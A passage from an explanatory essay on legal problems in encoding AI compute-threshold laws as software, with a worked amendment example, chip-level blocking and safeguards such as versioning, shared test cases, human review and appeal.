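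Early warnings could avoid some of this. Ansari describes a proposal by Janet Egan and Lennart Heim for cloud companies to set warnings at fixed fractions of a legal threshold. With the 30,000 chips from the opening example, a run reaches 80 percent of 10^26 operations on day 77 and the full amount on day 96. A warning at 80 percent would give the developer and the regulator about 19 days to settle a dispute before a block took effect. The warning would not help if a developer added a large batch of synthetic data that took the count past both marks at once.

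### An amendment that the code misses

Suppose a legislature lowers a reporting threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations from 1 July, as some of the proposals discussed earlier would do. The regulator's program still tests for 10^26. Four developers each train one model:

- Ash finished in May, after 4 × 10^25 operations.
- Birch has used 3 × 10^25 by 1 July and is still training.
- Cedar has used 6 × 10^24 by 1 July and will pass 10^25 later that month.
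- Dogwood starts in August and will use 5 × 10^25.

The program returns "no report due" for all four. The right answer depends on how the legislature worded the duty:

| A developer must report if, on or after 1 July, it ... | Ash | Birch | Cedar | Dogwood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| begins a run that will exceed 10^25 | No | No | No | Yes |
| passes 10^25 during a run | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| is training a model with more than 10^25 | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
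| has trained, or is training, a model with more than 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Under the second wording, Birch escapes the duty because it passed the new threshold before the law changed, even though by 1 July it has used five times as much compute as Cedar. Courts often presume that a new law does not punish past conduct, which would protect Ash from a penalty for training its model in May. The presumption would not necessarily excuse Ash from filing a report in July, because a legislature can impose new duties based on what people did earlier. A transitional clause can settle these questions, as in the EU's rules, which give providers of older models extra time to comply.

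Dogwood has to report under every wording. If it relies on the program and files nothing, it is in breach, unless the code itself has the force of law. Treating the code as evidence of meaning would not help Dogwood, since a program written for the old threshold is little evidence of what the legislature meant by the new one. If the program is official guidance with a protective clause, Dogwood must still report but faces no penalty for the delay. Without such a clause, Dogwood would have to hope for leniency, and the regulator might cite Pintarich to argue that no one had made a decision in its case.

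Chips that still used the old threshold to block runs would let Dogwood train without the permit that the new law required. Raising the threshold would do more immediate damage. Ansari cites a recommendation by Erben and colleagues that the EU raise its threshold from 10^25 to 10^26. If the EU did so, chips that still enforced the lower number would stop newly lawful runs until someone updated them. If a company had updated only half of its data centres, the same run could continue at one site and halt at another.

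### Safeguards

The divergence in the amendment example is the easiest kind to prevent. A dated version of the encoding would contain both thresholds and the date the second replaces the first. The programmer would still have to decide whether to compare that date with the start of a run, the moment the run passes the threshold, or the date of the report.

A version history should record both when a rule applies and when the programmers learned of it, because a court judgment often establishes what the law already was. The tribunal's treatment of the older Universal Credit decisions is an example. With both dates, a developer could show that it had followed the official reading available at the time, even if a court later rejected that reading.

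**Shared test cases** would have caught the outdated threshold as well. If the legislature or regulator had published Dogwood's case with the answer "report due", anyone could have run it before 1 July and seen the old program fail. Tests would have been less useful in Johnson, because the software would have passed every test that lawyers had based on the regulation. Someone would have had to notice that the correct answer under the regulation was unfair.

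The main reason to require that encodings be published is that developers, researchers and opponents can then look for results that conflict with the legal text. Publication also makes it easier for a developer to find a favourable mistake and keep quiet about it. A clause that protects people who rely on the official program should therefore exclude anyone who knew the program was wrong. The majority in *Quoine* used a similar idea when it asked whether a programmer had set out to exploit another person's mistake.

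**Sending doubtful results to a person** would have helped in Johnson. Documents from 2011 and 2012 show that officials had considered a trigger for an inquiry when someone's earnings changed sharply, but did not build it. Correcting 85,000 cases at an hour and a half each would take 127,500 hours, but AI rules apply to so few training runs that a regulator could spend weeks on each doubtful one. The reviewer also needs the authority to change the result. The tax officer in Pintarich had no such authority over the wording of his own letter.

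A clause that says whether the code or the legal text prevails is necessary and easy to write. For AI laws, the text should usually prevail, because the legislature debated it and the courts can interpret it. On its own, such a clause makes whoever trusted the program bear all the consequences of a government programming error. Also protecting them from penalties would leave the duty in place and give developers time to comply after a correction.

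New work on automated compliance makes these questions more pressing. Researchers at the Institute for Law and AI, a think tank, have argued that AI could do much of the work of complying with AI regulation. In 2026, Cullen O'Keefe and Kevin Frazier proposed delaying some duties until automation made compliance cheap enough. Such a law would also need a way to check that the software was accurate, because a program that skipped the synthetic-data question would cost less to run than one that handled it properly. In 2025, O'Keefe and other colleagues argued for designing AI agents to obey the law themselves. An agent that read the current statute would avoid the outdated threshold, but two agents could interpret the same clause differently, as AI models did with Article 5 of the AI Act.

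**Appeal** matters most for blocking, where it has to be fast because a developer that wins after six months may recover money but not its place in a competitive market. A law that allowed blocking could require a hearing within days, give the court power over whoever can unlock the chips, and make the block expire if the regulator did not justify it in time. Automatic expiry would itself be a default on "unknown", and the public would bear the risks of delay instead of the developer.
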